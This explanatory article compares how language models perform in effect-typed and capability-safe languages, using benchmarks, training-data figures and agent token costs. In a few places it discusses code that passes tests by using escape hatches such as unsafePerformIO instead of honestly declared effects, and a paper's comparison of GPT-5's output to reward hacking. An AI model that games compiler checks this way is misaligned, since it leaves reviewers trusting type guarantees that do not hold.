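# How well language models write code in effect-typed and capability-safe languages

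## Effect types, capabilities and escape hatches

Effect-typed and capability-safe programming languages limit what a piece of code may do apart from computing its answer. In most languages, any function can read a file, send data over the network or change a variable that other code relies on. To find out whether it does, a programmer must read its body and the body of every function it calls. An effect-typed language such as Haskell, Koka or Flix records these effects in the function's type, where the compiler can check them. In a capability-safe language, code can use a file or a network connection only if other code has given it access. Both guarantees are attractive when a language model writes the code and no person reads all of it. But models learn to program largely from public code, and little of it is written in these languages.

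A *side effect* is anything a function does besides returning a value, such as reading a file, printing or changing shared data. An *effect type* is the part of a function's type that lists the side effects the function may have. The *effect checker* is the part of a compiler that rejects code with side effects not listed in its declared effect type.

### One small task, four signatures

Take a file with one price per line, in whole cents, and a function that reads the file and adds the prices up. In Python it might look like this:

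```python
def total(path: str) -> int:
    with open(path) as prices:
        return sum(int(line) for line in prices)
```

The first line is the signature. It shows only that `total` takes a string and returns an integer. A function that counted the letters in the string could have the same signature, and so could one that uploaded the file to a server before adding it up.

The Haskell signature has one extra word:

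```haskell
total :: FilePath -> IO Int
```

`FilePath` is Haskell's name for a string that holds a path. `IO Int` is the type of an action that may interact with the outside world and then produces an integer, and it is distinct from a plain `Int`. A Haskell programmer would usually put the arithmetic in a second function, `sumPrices :: String -> Int`, which works on text already in memory. Trying to read a file inside `sumPrices` causes a compile error, because reading a file gives an `IO String` where the code needs a `String`. The weakness of `IO` is that it does not distinguish between kinds of effect, so reading a price list, deleting it and emailing it all have the same effect type.

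Koka, a research language that Daan Leijen developed at Microsoft, has finer labels. A function type there has three parts, as Leijen (2024) explains in *The Koka Programming Language*: the types of the arguments, the effects and the type of the result. Programmers can declare effects of their own:

```koka
effect price-file
  ctl read-lines( path : string ) : list<string>

fun total( path : string ) : <price-file,exn> int
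```

The first two lines create an effect with one operation, reading the lines of a file. The last line is the signature, and the part in angle brackets is an *effect row*, a list of effects. `total` may use the price-file operation, and it may raise an exception (`exn`), for instance when a line holds no number. The row has no `console`, so the function cannot print, and no `div`, the label for code that may never finish. According to Microsoft's *Koka*, an expression whose type lacks `exn` never throws an unhandled exception. To save time, a programmer can write `io` instead of a precise row. Microsoft (2012) defined `io` in early slides as shorthand for `<st<global>,div,exn,ndet>`, which covers changes to global state, endless loops, exceptions and unpredictable results. A reader learns about as much from `io` in a Koka signature as from `IO` in a Haskell one.

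In Flix, a language from Aarhus University, effects come after a backslash:

```flix
def total(path: String): Result[String, Int32] \ FileRead
```

The `Result` type means that the caller gets either an error message or a sum. `FileRead` is a standard library effect that covers reading files but not writing them. The Flix project's introductory book has a similar function, a word counter with the signature `Unit \ { FileRead, IO }`. The word counter also needs `IO` because it prints its results.

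The differences show up when a programmer edits the body of `total`, for example by adding a line that prints each price to find a bug. The Python and Haskell signatures stay the same, in Haskell's case because `IO` already covers printing. Koka's checker rejects the new body until the programmer adds `console` to the row. In Flix, which also rejects the new body, adding `IO` fixes the error, but the signature then allows nearly anything. Adding the narrower `Console` effect instead, and printing through it, keeps the signature informative.

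To reach its verdict an effect checker collects the effects of every call in the body, subtracts those that a *handler* takes care of, and compares what remains with the declared effects. A handler is a block of code that supplies the meaning of an effect's operations, much as an exception handler decides what happens after an exception. The subtraction is visible in a library signature from Flix's *FileRead*:

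```flix
def handle(f: a -> b \ ef): a -> b \ (ef - FileRead) + IO
```

This function accepts any function `f` with effects `ef` and returns a version that has the `IO` effect instead of `FileRead`, because the handler actually opens the file. Effects also pass through functions that take other functions as arguments. Koka's `map`, which applies a function to each element of a list, has exactly the effects of the function it applies, so if that function prints, the type of the `map` call shows it.

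### Handing over the file

An effect type limits the kind of action and usually leaves the target open. With the Flix signature above, `total` could ignore its `path` and read a password file. Capabilities close this gap. A *capability* is a value that a program must hold in order to use a resource, such as a file handle or a network permission. In the capability version of the task, the caller opens the price list and passes the open file as an argument:

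```python
from typing import TextIO

def total(prices: TextIO) -> int:
    return sum(int(line) for line in prices)
```

The path is gone, and whoever calls `total` decides which file it gets. In Python this is only a convention, because the body can still call `open` on any path. A *capability-safe language* is a language, or a restricted subset of one, in which code can reach a resource only through capabilities that other code has given it. In such a language the body has no `open` to call, so the argument list covers everything `total` can touch. Scala's safe mode and capability-restricted JavaScript aim for this property.

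Some effect systems give programmers partial control over file access. In the Haskell library effectful, the function `withFile` opens a file and passes its handle to another function as a value. Its signature in Hackage's *Effectful.FileSystem.IO* requires a `FileSystem` effect, which is narrower than `IO`. The handle identifies one file, though code with the `FileSystem` effect could still open another. Flix programmers can wrap a call in a handler that permits only certain directories, or only reading. According to Flix's *FileSystem*, a forbidden operation then fails with a "permission denied" error at run time. The compiler still accepts the program, so this protection comes later than that of the effect type, which is checked at compile time.

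### Why Rust belongs in the comparison

Rust has no general effect types. The Rust signature `fn total(path: &str) -> i32` gives a reader as little information about side effects as the Python one, and any ordinary function in safe Rust may open files, print or use the network. Rust's compiler instead tracks ownership and borrowing. Each value has one owner, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code may borrow the value through either any number of read-only references or one mutable reference. The `&` in `&str` marks a borrow, so `total` can read the path without owning it. Leijen counts borrow checking and Haskell's separation of pure code among the few fundamentally new concepts that recent languages have introduced.

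Rust is a useful comparison because its compiler, like an effect checker, enforces a rule that has no counterpart in Python and rejects some programs that would run correctly, and the language has a documented way to bypass part of the checking. Rust also has much more public code than Koka or Flix, and many more people have run benchmarks on it. Its results apply to effect types only by analogy, since a model that reliably satisfies the borrow checker may still put a file read where it does not belong, which Rust's rules do not forbid.

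### Escape hatches

An *escape hatch* is a documented language feature that lets the programmer bypass a compiler check. Haskell's best-known one is `unsafePerformIO`, of type `IO a -> a`, which turns an action with possible side effects into a plain value. *System.IO.Unsafe* calls it the "back door" into `IO` and states that the action should be free of side effects and independent of its environment. Reading a price list from disk doesn't meet this condition, because the file can change. A programmer could still use `unsafePerformIO` to give `total`, a function that sums the prices in the file, the type `FilePath -> Int`. The compiler would then treat `total` as pure and could reuse an old sum after the prices had changed. The effectful library has its own escape hatch, `reallyUnsafeLiftMapIO`, which can bring arbitrary `IO` actions into pure computations, according to Hackage's *Effectful.Dispatch.Static.Unsafe*.

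In Flix the equivalent is `unchecked_cast`. Writing `unchecked_cast(e as _ \ {})` declares that the expression `e` has no effects, whatever it really does, and Flix's *Unchecked Type and Effect Casts* warns programmers never to do this to effectful code. The similarly named `checked_cast` and `checked_ecast` are harmless because the compiler verifies each use, as Flix's *Checked Type and Effect Casts* explains. Searching Flix programs for the word "cast" will therefore overcount evasion.

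Koka's standard library has a function, `unsafe-total`, that runs an action and types the result as though the action had no effects. Rust's escape hatch is the `unsafe` keyword. Inside an `unsafe` block, a programmer can dereference raw pointers and call functions marked `unsafe`. The programmer is responsible for the safety of those operations, but the compiler still checks ordinary references. Python has no effect checker, but `typing.cast` and the comment `# type: ignore` silence the separate tools that check its type annotations.

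### How much code there is to learn from

A model learns a language's syntax, library names and habits from examples, and where examples are few it tends to fill the gaps from languages it has seen more of. A *scarce language* is one with little public code, and so little training text for models. The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training data, so researchers use open collections to estimate what it contains. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, a study of how coding agents behave in different languages, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) use The Stack v2, a large public collection of source code. They report in a footnote that it contains around 200 GB each of Python and Java, 12 GB of Rust and even less OCaml. They hypothesize that commercial models learn from a similar mixture.

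Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Name of the Stack v2*, who built the collection, list exact sizes for 32 popular languages. These are the relevant ones from the set on which they trained their largest model:

| Language | Code in GB | Python's size divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 199.68 | 0.96 |
| Python | 191.61 | 1 |
| Rust | 12.43 | 15 |
| Scala | 11.30 | 17 |
| Haskell | 4.17 | 46 |

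Lozhkov and colleagues had about 480 GB of Java but capped it at 200 GB to put the big languages on a more equal footing. Their list doesn't include OCaml, Koka or Flix. For OCaml, a rough substitute is Hugging Face's breakdown of a separate collection of GitHub commits, in which Rust has a share of 0.40 percent, Scala 0.22, Haskell 0.17 and OCaml 0.14. Koka is surely far below OCaml and Haskell, since Leijen himself describes it as a research language that is not ready for production use and still lacks package management.

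These sizes overstate how much relevant code there is. The 4 GB of Haskell includes all kinds of Haskell code, most of which presumably uses plain `IO`, so a model has seen much less code with finer effects such as effectful's. Likewise, the 11 GB of Scala is ordinary Scala, most of it written without a safe mode.

The numbers are also getting old, since the code in The Stack v2 dates from 2023. Its successor, which Hugging Face released in 2026, includes code up to August 2025 and has a training set of 15.9 terabytes, compared with 2.0 terabytes for version 2. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* also reports that a bug had made version 2 discard more files than intended. The absolute amounts have grown, though it is less clear by how much for Haskell or OCaml. Hugging Face warns that widely used languages are still heavily overrepresented relative to niche ones.

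### Writing the code and writing it honestly

Researchers usually test whether models can write code in these languages by giving a model a set of tasks and counting the programs that compile and pass all tests. A separate question is whether each program is an *honest solution*, meaning that the checker accepts it because it obeys the rule, with no escape hatch and no weakened requirement.

In the price list example, code can pass its tests even though its types describe its effects poorly. A Haskell `total` of type `FilePath -> Int`, built on `unsafePerformIO`, would return the right sum in an ordinary test, so a benchmark that checks only test results would count it as a success. A Flix programmer can avoid escape hatches altogether by declaring `IO` on every function, which the Flix book calls bad programming style but the compiler accepts. Tests alone catch neither problem, so a study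 of whether types describe effects accurately has to inspect the source code or restrict what the compiler will accept. Far fewer studies do this than rely on tests alone.

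## Single-attempt tests: Haskell, OCaml and Scala against Java and Python

Most measurements of how well models write Haskell, OCaml or Scala come from *single-attempt tests*. The model receives a task description, usually with the opening lines of the function, and writes one program, with no chance to revise it. The *pass rate*, which many papers call pass@1, is the share of tasks for which this program passes all tests. A program that does not compile counts as a failure. A strict compiler can therefore lower a model's score but never raise it, because the model never receives the error messages.

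### The same puzzles in four languages

The most direct evidence on typed functional languages comes from the FPEval benchmark in *Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026). The study asked three OpenAI models to solve 721 free puzzles from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The models had to solve each puzzle in Haskell, OCaml, Scala and Java, with Java as the baseline. The study did not test Python. The set has 184 easy, 346 medium and 191 hard puzzles.

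LeetCode has no starter code for Haskell or OCaml, so Lang and colleagues wrote a converter that turns the site's Python starter code into typed signatures. A parameter of type `List[List[int]]` in Python becomes `[[Int]]` in Haskell, and the model fills in the body. Any flaw in the converter would lower the Haskell and OCaml scores but not the Scala and Java scores.

Each program had to pass LeetCode's public examples and a set of hidden tests. For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote a small Python function to generate ten hidden test inputs, emphasizing edge cases. A test harness compiled and ran every program in an isolated container.

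The three models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, but Lang and colleagues switched this off to keep the comparison with the older models fair. Its results, in percent of tasks, were:

| GPT-5, reasoning off | Haskell | OCaml | Scala | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests | 42.3 | 52.2 | 58.4 | 61.1 |
| Compiles but fails a test | 32.6 | 33.4 | 32.4 | 27.5 |
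| Does not compile | 24.3 | 13.7 | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| Runs out of time | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 6.8 |

In Haskell, OCaml and Scala alike, about a third of programs compile and then fail a test, so nearly all of the difference in their pass rates comes from programs that do not compile. Among GPT-5's programs that compile, 56 percent pass in Haskell, 60 percent in OCaml and 64 percent in both Scala and Java, which narrows the gap between Haskell and Java from 19 points to 8. The gap in problem solving may be somewhat larger than 8 points, because the programs that compile are probably more often answers to the easier puzzles.

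Compile errors don't always lower a model's pass rate, because some of them catch programs that would have failed anyway. This seems to have happened with Qwen2.5 14B, a mid-sized model, in *PROBE* (2026), another code generation benchmark. In C++, 26 percent of its programs did not compile, compared with 1 percent in Python. Its pass rates were still close, 35 percent in C++ and 38 percent in Python, because many more of the Python programs crashed or ran out of time. In FPEval, by contrast, Haskell's extra compile errors are matched by an almost equal drop in passes.

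Newer models still write many programs that don't compile, and they still do worse in Haskell than in Java. The share of OCaml programs that failed to compile fell from 43 percent with GPT-3.5 to 21 percent with GPT-4o and 14 percent with GPT-5. In Haskell, it went from 26 percent to 21 and then 24. The Haskell pass rate tripled over the same three models, but Java's rose nearly as fast, so Haskell's stayed between 62 and 69 percent of Java's.

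Lang and colleagues suspect that the models have seen too little Haskell and OCaml. This may explain why both trail Java, but not why Haskell trails OCaml, since Haskell has slightly more public code in the collection of GitHub commits that Hugging Face analysed. A breakdown of the Haskell errors might help explain this gap, but the paper counts syntax and type errors together.

Part of Java's lead may come from memorised solutions. Lang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's pass rates on puzzles released before and after its training data ended. The rate fell from 52.0 to 32.8 percent in Java and from 35.8 to 21.6 percent in Scala, but stayed low and stable in Haskell and OCaml. Programmers post many Java solutions to LeetCode puzzles online and few Haskell ones, so one would expect this pattern if GPT-4o had seen some of the answers. If its Haskell rate on the new puzzles was near its overall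 27 percent, Haskell trailed Java by only about 6 points there, compared with 16.5 on the full set.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The repair experiments start from 287 correct Haskell programs by GPT-5, which is 39.8 percent of 721, but the paper gives the pass rate as 42.3 percent elsewhere. For GPT-3.5, the Haskell and Scala pass rates in the main table match the counts after repair, not before it. These discrepancies don't change the order of the languages, but a difference of two or three points between figures in this paper means little.

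### Repairs and style

After the first attempt, Lang and colleagues had the models revise their programs in two ways. In the simpler one, they told the model that its code had quality problems, failed its tests and was not idiomatic, and asked for a better program. In the other, they added feedback from style-checking tools and hand-written advice for common mistakes.

Neither kind of repair helped much with correctness. Simple repair took GPT-5 from 287 to 301 correct programs in Haskell, from 376 to 396 in OCaml and from 420 to 431 in Scala. Repair with advice gave 295, 391 and 433. The gain of 14 in Haskell is small, given that about 175 of GPT-5's Haskell programs had failed to compile. One reason may be that the paper's ten Haskell instructions all concern style or efficiency, such as removing redundant brackets, although Haskell had the most compile errors. The OCaml list, by contrast,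 begins with type errors, unknown names and syntax errors.

Models gain more when they are given the actual errors over several rounds, which is closer to how a coding agent works. In *AutoCodeBench*, a Tencent study (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 improved from 48.1 to 59.7 percent over three rounds with execution errors fed back to it.

Lang and colleagues also measured style. They applied *linters*, tools that flag questionable code without running it, to the programs that had passed all tests, and called a program clean if no linter flagged it. For GPT-5, 45 percent of the correct programs were clean in Haskell, 44 percent in OCaml, 57 percent in Scala and 51 percent in Java. GPT-4o had higher shares in all four languages, including 61 percent in OCaml and 77 percent in Scala, though the two models were nearly level in Haskell.

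Lang and colleagues compare this decline to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. A more ordinary explanation is that GPT-5 solved many more puzzles, and the additional ones were probably harder and needed longer programs, which tend to trigger more linter warnings. In absolute numbers, GPT-5 wrote more clean and correct programs than GPT-4o in every language, for example about 129 against 90 in Haskell and 239 against 216 in Scala. Many of the warnings are also trivial. The most common were for unnecessary lambdas and function arguments in Haskell, and for redundant semicolons and parentheses in OCaml. Repair with advice raised GPT-5's clean share to 91 percent in OCaml and 63 percent in Haskell.

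Lang and colleagues report that 88 percent of GPT-5's Haskell programs contain *imperative patterns*, meaning code that works by changing variables step by step, as most Java and Python programs do. The figure was 63 percent for GPT-4o and 53 percent for GPT-3.5. These figures don't show that GPT-5 puts side effects into Haskell, because the script that counted the patterns searched Haskell programs for "manual let-bindings" and "excessive if-then-else", which are not side effects. In Scala it searched for mutable variables, mutable collections and loops, and in OCaml for mutable references and assignments.

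A `let` in Haskell gives a name to a value, and no later line can change that value. Here is a function that averages a list of prices:

```haskell
averagePrice :: [Int] -> Int
averagePrice prices =
  let n = length prices
  in if n == 0 then 0 else sum prices `div` n
```

This code has no side effects, and most Haskell programmers would find nothing wrong with it, but the script could well flag it because it contains a `let` and an `if`. Lang and colleagues' example of *good* functional style in Haskell contains `let mid = init xs`. One of the linter rules they list even recommends `let` for pure values, so a program can be counted as imperative because it follows the linter's advice.

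The OCaml figure of 80 percent and the Scala figure of 94 percent are more informative, because OCaml's references and Scala's `var` create mutable variables. However, a counter that exists only inside one function doesn't affect the code that calls that function.

### Puzzles without side effects

A Haskell pass rate from FPEval reveals little about effects either. Each task is a LeetCode puzzle that supplies numbers or strings and requires a value in return. The converter provides the type signature, which looks like `[[Int]] -> Int` and has no `IO` in it, so a model could pass all 721 tasks without writing an effect type. The tasks resemble the pure `sumPrices` from the price list example, not `total`, which has to open a file.

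A weak score is just as hard to interpret. Some of GPT-5's Haskell compile errors may have come from a misplaced effect, such as a leftover print statement in a function with a pure type. Others surely came from misspelled names or mismatched number types, and the published categories do not separate the two kinds of error.

For OCaml and ordinary Scala the connection is weaker still, because their compilers do not check effects. The OCaml compiler accepts a function of type `int list -> int` even if it prints, reads a file or changes a global variable. These scores measure whether models can write typed functional code, which is a prerequisite for working in Koka or Flix, but they do not test the effect checking that makes those languages different.

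### Does more training text mean a higher pass rate?

The usual explanation for such gaps is that models do best in the languages most common in their training data. *MultiPL-E* (2022), which translated a Python benchmark into 18 other languages, found that OpenAI's Codex did better in frequently used languages than in rarer ones. But Codex did best in JavaScript, and it passed more than 40 percent of the tasks in Rust, Scala and Lua, compared with 45.9 percent in Python.

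Pass rates now differ little among the most common languages. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 passed 99.3 percent of easy LeetCode tasks in Python and 98.7 percent in Java, and Python was slightly ahead at nearly all difficulty levels. So FPEval's Java baseline is probably a little lower than a Python baseline would have been.

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of the explanation because it uses identical tasks in 12 languages, both common and scarce. The tasks are puzzles from programming competitions, and each pass rate is an average over ten runs. The main comparison includes only tasks published between February and May 2025, to limit memorised answers. All 24 models are publicly available, which leaves out the strongest commercial systems. On average the models passed 48 percent of the tasks in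 Python, about 44 percent in Java and less than 29 percent in Scala, the lowest of the 12. Rust was in the middle group, between 33 and 39 percent.

These averages fit the explanation, but the individual models' results fit it less well. The first row below repeats the amounts of code in The Stack v2, and the other rows give pass rates in percent.

| | Python | Java | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
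| Code in The Stack v2 (GB) | 192 | 200 | 12.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | 71.1 | 70.4 | 70.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 73.9 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 40.8 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

Rust and Scala have about the same amount of public code, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scores 16 points higher in Rust than in Scala. Qwen3 scores 10 points lower in Rust, and DeepSeek-R1 scores about the same in both. GPT-OSS-120B also writes Rust as well as Python, although there is far less public Rust code. The Stack figures are only a proxy for what these models trained on, but the total amount of code can't fully explain the scores, because the ranking of Rust and Scala varies by model.

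Training after pretraining appears to matter a great deal. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B comes close to DeepSeek-R1 in Python but fails almost completely in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to a lack of explicit training in several languages, and suspect that reasoning training in particular relies heavily on Python. If so, a model's pretraining data may include plenty of Rust even though its reasoning training used only Python.

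The task format also matters. In FPEval, GPT-5 scored only 3 points lower in Scala than in Java, while the average gap in Multi-LCB was about 15 points. FPEval's Scala tasks come from LeetCode and include a function signature. In Multi-LCB, the model must write a whole program that reads its input as text and prints the answer, and Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that some models may fail because of the input format rather than the puzzle. Reading and printing are side effects, so this format is slightly more relevant to effects. But Multi-LCB doesn't include Haskell, and none of its 12 languages has general effect types.

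Multi-LCB also gives an idea of how much GPT-5's scores suffered because FPEval switched off its reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B scored 56.0 percent in Python and 42.2 percent in Scala with low reasoning, and 71.1 and 54.1 percent with medium reasoning, so the gap between the languages widened slightly. With reasoning, GPT-5 would probably have passed far more of FPEval's Haskell tasks, but it might well still have done worse in Haskell than in Java.

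### Elixir, the hard case

Results from a Tencent study seem to contradict the training-data explanation most directly. Chou and colleagues ran more than 30 models on their benchmark of 3,920 problems in 20 languages. Pass rates were highest in Elixir, a functional language that the study classes as low-resource. Claude Opus 4 passed 80.3 percent of the Elixir problems and 40.3 percent of the Python ones. At least one model solved 97.5 percent of the Elixir set.

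Unlike FPEval and Multi-LCB, Chou and colleagues' benchmark has different problems for each language. They had DeepSeek-V3 write Python solutions and problems based on real code, and then translated into Elixir some problems that they had not used for Python. To remove easy problems, they had a weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempt each one ten times and discarded those it solved every time. This filter removed a quarter of the Python problems. In less common languages, the weaker model often failed even simple problems, so these stayed in the benchmark. Chou and colleagues think this is probably why strong models score so well in those languages.

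A smaller version of the benchmark makes the point clearer. For this "Lite" set, Chou and colleagues dropped problems with fewer than two successes across all models and then kept those with the fewest successes. The results for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning were:

| | Pass rate, full set (%) | Pass rate, Lite set (%) | Problems kept for Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir | 80.3 | 65.6 | 61 of 198 |
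| C# | 74.9 | 82.5 | 80 of 199 |
| Racket | 68.9 | 77.4 | 106 of 196 |
| Java | 55.9 | 64.8 | 88 of 188 |
| Scala | 50.3 | 60.8 | 97 of 199 |
| Python | 40.3 | 56.9 | 65 of 196 |
| Rust | 38.7 | 67.5 | 80 of 199 |

On the Lite set, Elixir loses its lead, and Rust rises from the bottom of the table to just above Elixir. These large shifts suggest that the full set's ranking mostly reflects how hard each language's problems are, so Python's low score is weak evidence that models write Python badly. The Lite set doesn't rank languages any better, because its selection rule pushes every language towards the same difficulty.

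*McEval* (2024), which likewise has different tasks for each language, is further evidence against the idea that Elixir is naturally easy for models. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model passed 2 percent of the Elixir tasks and 49 percent of the Java tasks, while a Qwen model of the same size passed 14 and 47 percent. Both passed 2 percent of the Haskell tasks. These models are old and small, and larger ones have clearly learned a lot of Elixir since.

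Elixir's creator, who is not a neutral judge, accepts the Tencent ranking and offers reasons for it in Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*. One is that data in Elixir never changes after it is created, so a reader can understand a function without knowing what the rest of the program does. But ordinary Haskell data doesn't change either, and GPT-5 did worst in Haskell. He also points out that Elixir has remained at version 1 since 2014, so ten-year-old examples still work and the training text contains few contradictions. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

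Another of his remarks, that Elixir's compiler reports most problems as warnings, may be more relevant to single-attempt tests, because a program with a questionable line still runs. In Haskell, many mistakes of that kind stop the program from compiling, and a quarter of GPT-5's programs in FPEval failed to compile. But leniency cannot be the main cause either, because C# and Kotlin have strict type checkers and came second and third for Claude Opus 4 in the full set.

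The strongest evidence that training text matters comes from languages with very little of it. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, translated 227 difficult puzzles into nine languages and gave them to GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models. Pass rates ranged from 59 to 89 percent in Python and Java, and from 27 to 84 percent in a group of scarcer languages that includes Haskell. They were between 0 and 1 percent in Gleam and MoonBit, two young languages that had 2,900 and 400 public GitHub repositories in July 2025. Haskell had 155,000, under 1 percent of Python's number, so a small fraction of Python's text is apparently enough for a strong model to reach most of its Python pass rate.

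Giagnorio and colleagues then gave open Qwen models more training text, using the little Gleam and MoonBit code they could collect from about 2,400 repositories. Pass rates on the same puzzles rose to around 15 percent, and to more than 25 percent when they also transferred the ability to follow instructions from another version of the model. Because the languages and puzzles were the same, the gain must come from the training.

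## Coding agents with a compiler: what the same result costs in Rust, OCaml and Haskell

A *coding agent* is a language model that can repeatedly edit files and run the compiler and tests. In FPEval, a quarter of GPT-5's Haskell programs did not compile. An agent could read the error messages and correct such programs, but each correction takes more text, and so more time and money. Once a model can use a compiler, the cost of a working program is therefore a more informative measure of a language than the pass rate.

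As a rough calculation, suppose that each draft has a 24 percent chance of not compiling, GPT-5's rate in Haskell, regardless of what happened to earlier drafts. The chance of three failures in a row is then 0.24³, or about 1.4 percent, and the model needs 1 / (1 − 0.24), or about 1.3, drafts on average to get one that compiles. The large gap in a single-attempt test becomes a tiny gap in success and a 30 percent increase in drafts. A real agent's drafts aren't independent, though. An error message should make the next draft better, but a model that doesn't know which rule it has broken may break it repeatedly.

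Researchers usually measure an agent's resource use in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Wu and colleagues count output tokens, including the model's reasoning even when the provider hides it, but leave input tokens out of their main comparison. An agent rereads its whole conversation at every turn, so its input can grow very large, but providers can store the unchanged part and process it with less computation.

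### One hundred problems in four languages

The best-controlled comparison of these costs is by Wu and colleagues, who gave the same 100 problems to the same simple agent in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. They drew the problems at random from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest puzzles, using only those in which the program reads and prints text, so they can be solved in any language. Five models attempted each problem once in each language, for a total of 2,000 runs. Three of the models are open (Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3.6 35B and GLM-5.2) and two are commercial (GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

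The agent could see all the tests for a problem, typically about 22, and had a script to run them. The prompt told it that no other tests mattered and to submit as soon as these passed. It had ten minutes and 40 turns, where a turn is one response from the model, including its commands. For Rust and OCaml, the agent started with a working project configuration.

| | Solved in Python (%) | Solved in Rust (%) | Solved in OCaml (%) | Rust tokens relative to Python | OCaml tokens relative to Python |
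|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 84 | 86 | 62 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 84 | 84 | 77 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 98 | 97 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 96 | 95 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

A problem counts as solved here if the agent wrote a program that passed all tests at any point in the run. By this measure, the choice of language made little difference to the three strongest models' results, though Sonnet did slightly better in Rust and OCaml than in Python. Gemma's solve rate was 22 points lower in OCaml than in Python, and Qwen's was 7 points lower. All five models used significantly more tokens in OCaml than in Python, and all except Gemma also used significantly more in Rust.

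Scarce training text can't fully explain the extra tokens. Qwen, GLM, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet used 1.18 to 1.34 times as many tokens in Java as in Python, although the public collections contain about as much Java as Python. GPT-5.5 and GLM also used slightly more tokens in Rust than in OCaml, even though there is more public Rust code. The models' later training may favour Python, as Ivanova and colleagues suspect of reasoning training, or a strict compiler may itself increase token use.

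### What a ratio of 1.69 means

The ratios in the table come from a *mixed-effects model*, a statistical method that separates the influence of the language from that of the problem. Differences between problems account for 73 to 97 percent of the variation in token use, depending on the model, so they could easily hide a language effect. Wu and colleagues fitted this equation for each model:

log(output tokens) = baseline of the problem + effect of the language + random variation

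The equation gives each problem its own baseline and sets Python's effect to zero. Because the equation uses logarithms, adding an effect to the logarithm multiplies the number of tokens. Qwen's effect for OCaml is about 0.525, which corresponds to about e^0.525 ≈ 1.69 times as many tokens as Python for the same problem.

Qwen's median Python run produced 2,830 output tokens. A problem that takes that many tokens in Python should take about 1.69 times as many in OCaml, or 4,780, an increase of roughly 1,950. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio is 1.44 to 1.98, so the OCaml run would use between about 4,100 and 5,600 tokens.

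But Qwen's median OCaml run used 8,546 tokens, 3.0 times the Python median, while its total over all 100 problems was only 1.12 times as high in OCaml as in Python. Both ratios and the mixed-effects model's estimate are correct. A hypothetical test with two problems shows how they can differ so much. The easy problem takes 1,000 tokens in Python and 3,000 in OCaml, a ratio of 3. The hard one takes 20,000 in either language, a ratio of 1, because the agent works until its time runs out. The mixed-effects model averages these ratios on the logarithmic scale, which gives √(3 × 1), or 1.73. The totals are 23,000 tokens in OCaml and 21,000 in Python, a ratio of 1.10. Something similar probably happened with Qwen, which hit the time limit on 18 problems in each language.

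A programmer with a routine task should therefore expect a larger penalty than the totals suggest, while somebody who pays for a large, mixed workload may barely notice one. Wu and colleagues also divide all tokens, including those from failed runs, by the number of problems solved. For Gemma this comes to 45,390 tokens in OCaml and 31,768 in Python. For GPT-5.5 it is 2,181 in OCaml and 1,998 in Python, and Rust is the highest at 2,630. For Sonnet, Python is the highest, at 6,099 tokens compared with 5,648 in OCaml, because a few very long Python runs outweigh the tokens Python saves on ordinary problems.

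The extra cost is small for tasks of this size. The 400 runs with GPT-5.5 cost around $100 at July 2026 prices, or 25 cents each, so a 30 percent increase adds roughly seven cents per problem.

### Where the extra tokens go

Agents write more output tokens in OCaml than in Python, and almost all of the difference comes from what they write before and after the final program. Across the three open models, the median OCaml solution was 272 tokens long, compared with 190 for Python, 276 for Java and 303 for Rust. The median run produced 6,706 output tokens in OCaml and 2,548 in Python, and the final program is only about 5 percent of what the agent writes.

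To find out what this work was, Wu and colleagues ran the full test suite on every version of the program that an agent had saved, including versions the agent never tested. GPT-5.5's first Python version was correct for 90 of the 100 problems. In OCaml, its first version failed in 27 runs. It also spent 10% of its OCaml steps confused about build tools, file names and test output, compared with 1% in Python, even though the OCaml project was already set up.

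Gemma's trouble with OCaml was mostly with the language itself. Of its failed versions, 92 percent did not compile, and only 8 percent compiled and gave wrong answers. Here is an example of the kind of mistake that OCaml's compiler rejects, in a function that averages a list of prices in cents:

```ocaml
let average prices =
  float_of_int (List.fold_left (+) 0 prices)
  / float_of_int (List.length prices)
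```

The method is right, but `/` in OCaml divides only whole numbers, and the code needs `/.` to divide fractional ones. The fix is one added dot, but Gemma often failed to make corrections like this. On one problem it saved 14 versions in a row without progress, for part of that time alternating between exact copies of two earlier attempts. Once it identified the actual error, the program compiled and passed every test with its original algorithm. Of Gemma's 53 escapes from such loops in OCaml, 60 percent came from a specific fix for an error it had correctly named. It got stuck far less often in Python.

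The calculation with independent drafts doesn't hold here, because a model that doesn't understand the error will probably fail again. These loops used up all of Gemma's turns on 22 OCaml problems and Qwen's on 11, while neither model ran out of turns in Python. The stronger models almost never ran out of turns in any language, so the compiler's messages were evidently enough for them to fix their errors.

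Gemma's OCaml-to-Python ratio of 1.44 probably understates how difficult OCaml was for it. Gemma often kept rewriting programs that were already correct, renaming variables or making them faster, and it did this most in Python. The extra tokens raised the Python baseline, which lowered the ratio.

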